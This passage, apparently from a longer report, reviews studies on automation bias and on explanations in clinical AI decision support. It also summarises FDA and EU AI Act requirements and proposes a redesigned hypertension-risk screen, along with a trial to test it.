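Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A doctor could make an error of omission by not investigating a patient's breathlessness because the screen showed six low risks.

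The bias can be very strong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

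*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is a randomised study of whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray important to the model.

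Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out that heat maps give some protection. Even with heat maps, clinicians did much worse than without AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites this result in arguing that developers should put more effort into verifying predictions than into explaining them.

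The result may not apply to coded records, because a list of codes names each item, while a heat map can mark part of a lung without showing what the model detected there. But other experiments have also found that explanations add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

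In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received AI advice with either the model's performance figures, the contributions of individual features, or examples. Each group detected about 60% of the infected patients. This suggests that a short statement of the model's accuracy may be as useful as a list of reasons.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four displays on 153 primary care physicians, who tried to identify skin diseases from photographs. All four showed the model's prediction and confidence, and three added either a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and the display with only the prediction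 and confidence helped most.

The timing of the AI's suggestion also mattered. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis did worse than those who diagnosed first. Zewe's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that making users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's might be more effective. Clinicians could similarly enter their own estimate before seeing a complication model's, although this would take time in a busy clinic.

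Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, while the prediction alone lowered it by 14.6. So hospitals should not assume that a screen safe for doctors is also safe for patients to read at home.

### Explanation or validation

The trials bear on a disagreement about whether clinicians need explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, accept that explanations can help people study a model's behaviour over many patients. But they argue that current methods cannot justify a decision about one patient, because the user has to guess whether the model used the highlighted information sensibly. They put more trust in validation,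 which means thoroughly testing a model's predictions on new patients, including those at other hospitals.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that this objection applies mostly to images. A doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't know whether the model recognised a kidney. But health record items such as glucose and body mass index have clear meanings, so a clinician can consider whether they are sensible reasons for a prediction.

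The metformin case shows why a clear name isn't enough. Every doctor knows the drug, but its weight didn't show that including it had lowered the estimate. Cinà and colleagues' argument holds only if the explanation is also signed and faithful, and they acknowledge that explanations can be unreliable. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) examines methods for images, text and graphs, including attention, and concludes that they can't in general be relied on to justify decisions. Yet clinicians in a survey it cites described explainability as a means of justifying decisions.

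Cinà and colleagues argue more convincingly that validation can miss some faults. A model may treat a subgroup unfairly, depend on a spurious association or become unreliable when the data change. The asthma rule is one such fault, but the researchers found it by reading the system's general rules. Ghassemi and colleagues could therefore agree that the rules were useful to developers and still object to showing doctors an explanation for each patient.

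Another argument against explanations is that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, as long as trials show they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals let only specialists operate complex equipment such as X-ray machines, because the operators must know how it can fail. They also argue that training can reduce misuse of explanations. They compare this misuse to researchers' misunderstanding of p-values, which hasn't led researchers to give up significance tests.

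Both sides want thorough validation, but they disagree about whether clinicians can use explanations of single predictions to catch errors that validation missed. Jabbour and colleagues' result suggests that clinicians can't, but it comes from heat maps, where Cinà and colleagues would expect difficulty. A similar trial with a deliberately biased model of coded records would be a much fairer test. Until someone runs one, developers have good reason to use explanations in their own checks, but much less reason to assume that clinicians will benefit from them.

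### What the rules require

In the United States, the design of the screen can affect whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on 29 January, replaced one from 6 January. Software that meets every condition is exempt, and the FDA regulates other decision support software as a device (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The conditions do not determine whether a hospital may use the software.

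The fourth condition matters most for explanations. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the software must be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Law firms' summaries of the guidance give the details. Frier Levitt lists the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds relevant patient information and anything known to be missing.

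None of these items is an attention weight. A list of weights with nothing else would leave out most of what the agency recommends.

The agency also considers how urgent the decision is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition, but that the guidance doesn't settle which decisions are time-critical. A six-month forecast seems less likely to count than a sepsis alarm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is.

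The European Union's AI Act classifies most AI software as high-risk if it needs outside approval as a medical device. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that cover accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but it applies to a separate list of uses, and being a medical device doesn't by itself put a risk model on that list. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for medical devices start in August 2027.

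The rules thus call for a usable account of the system but don't prescribe a method. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* states too broadly that regulations require a justification for each automated clinical decision. Cinà and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which regulators let developers choose an explanation method but require them to defend the choice.

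### The metformin screen, rewritten

A screen of raw weights for the woman in the hypertension case would show an estimated risk of 23% and put metformin first, with diabetes a distant second. The 23% needs correcting before anything else, because a quarter of the women in the training data developed hypertension. Suppose the true share is 10%. The odds are then 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 instead of 0.25/0.75 = 0.333, so the developer can divide the odds of every estimate by 3:

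corrected odds = (0.233 / 0.767) / 3 = 0.101

corrected risk = 0.101 / 1.101 = 0.09

The same correction turns the estimate without metformin into 15% and the estimate without diabetes into 1%. It changes every log-odds by the same amount, so the relative sizes of the two effects stay the same. The correction is approximate because the training data left out women who developed other cardiac complications but not hypertension. The developer should check the corrected risks against outcomes in a complete group of patients.

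With these figures, the screen could contain the following:

| Part of the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Estimated risk | Hypertension within six months: 9%. Average for this group: 10%. |
| Raises the estimate | Type 2 diabetes (large effect). Without this code, the estimate would be about 1%. |
| Lowers the estimate | Metformin (smaller effect). Without this code, the estimate would be about 15%. |
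| Meaning | These effects describe the model. They are not a reason to start or stop a treatment. |
| Not shown | Effects of age, region, visit dates and diagnoses absent from the record. |
| Caution | Each effect comes from removing one code. Few patients take metformin without a diabetes diagnosis, so the 1% is especially uncertain. |
| Accuracy of the model | Ranks a woman who develops hypertension above one who doesn't 85% of the time, in insurance claims from 2012 to 2017. |
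| Test of the explanation | No results yet from other patients. |

The line about meaning is needed because clinicians may mistake an effect on the estimate for an effect on the patient. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of heart damage from cancer treatment, also warns against treating SHAP values as causes. A sentence on the screen may not be enough. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* recommends training clinicians in what the scores mean and showing the prediction's uncertainty.

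The last row is worded bluntly because Pham and colleagues tested only two patients. After a proper test, it could read, "In 430 of 500 test patients, removing the top code changed the estimate more than removing a random code." The result has to come from the same model, complication and explanation method.

Eight rows are too many to read at every appointment. Zhu and colleagues suggest showing the overall risk and the three main factors first, with details on request. Fredriksdotter and colleagues also recommend a simple default. For this patient, the first view should include the estimate, both effects with their directions, and the line about meaning.

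A screen for all six complications should also avoid repetition. If diabetes raises all six estimates by similar amounts, the screen should list it once, under general cardiac risk. The list for atrial fibrillation can then include only codes that affect that estimate clearly more than the other five.

### A trial of the screen

A developer can test the screen on past patients whose outcomes are known, so that mistakes in the trial harm nobody. The trial should randomly assign clinicians to one of four versions:

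- the estimated risk and the accuracy of the model
- the same, with a list of the patient's established risk factors made without the model
- the same as the first version, with the signed effects
- the same as the first version, with the effects shuffled among the codes

If the list of risk factors helps clinicians as much as the signed effects do, the benefit comes from reminding them of relevant facts rather than from explaining the model.

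The shuffled version shows whether clinicians use the content of the explanation or are just reassured by having one. If they decide as well with shuffled effects as with the real ones, the real ones aren't helping. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this kind. The researchers shuffled the contributions among the features, asked experts to check that none of the results was plausible by accident, and showed them to doctors without saying they had been shuffled.

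The trial should include enough wrong predictions to measure how often clinicians catch them, including some from a systematic fault like the asthma rule. Each clinician should give an estimate for the patient before seeing the screen. The researchers can then count how often the screen changed a wrong judgement to a right one and how often it did the reverse. They should report these counts separately for each complication and for junior and senior clinicians.

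The developer should also decide in advance what result would justify showing the effects. If showing them doesn't help clinicians make better decisions or catch more errors than the first version does, the screen should show the risk and the model's accuracy. The developer can still use the explanations to find faults in the model.
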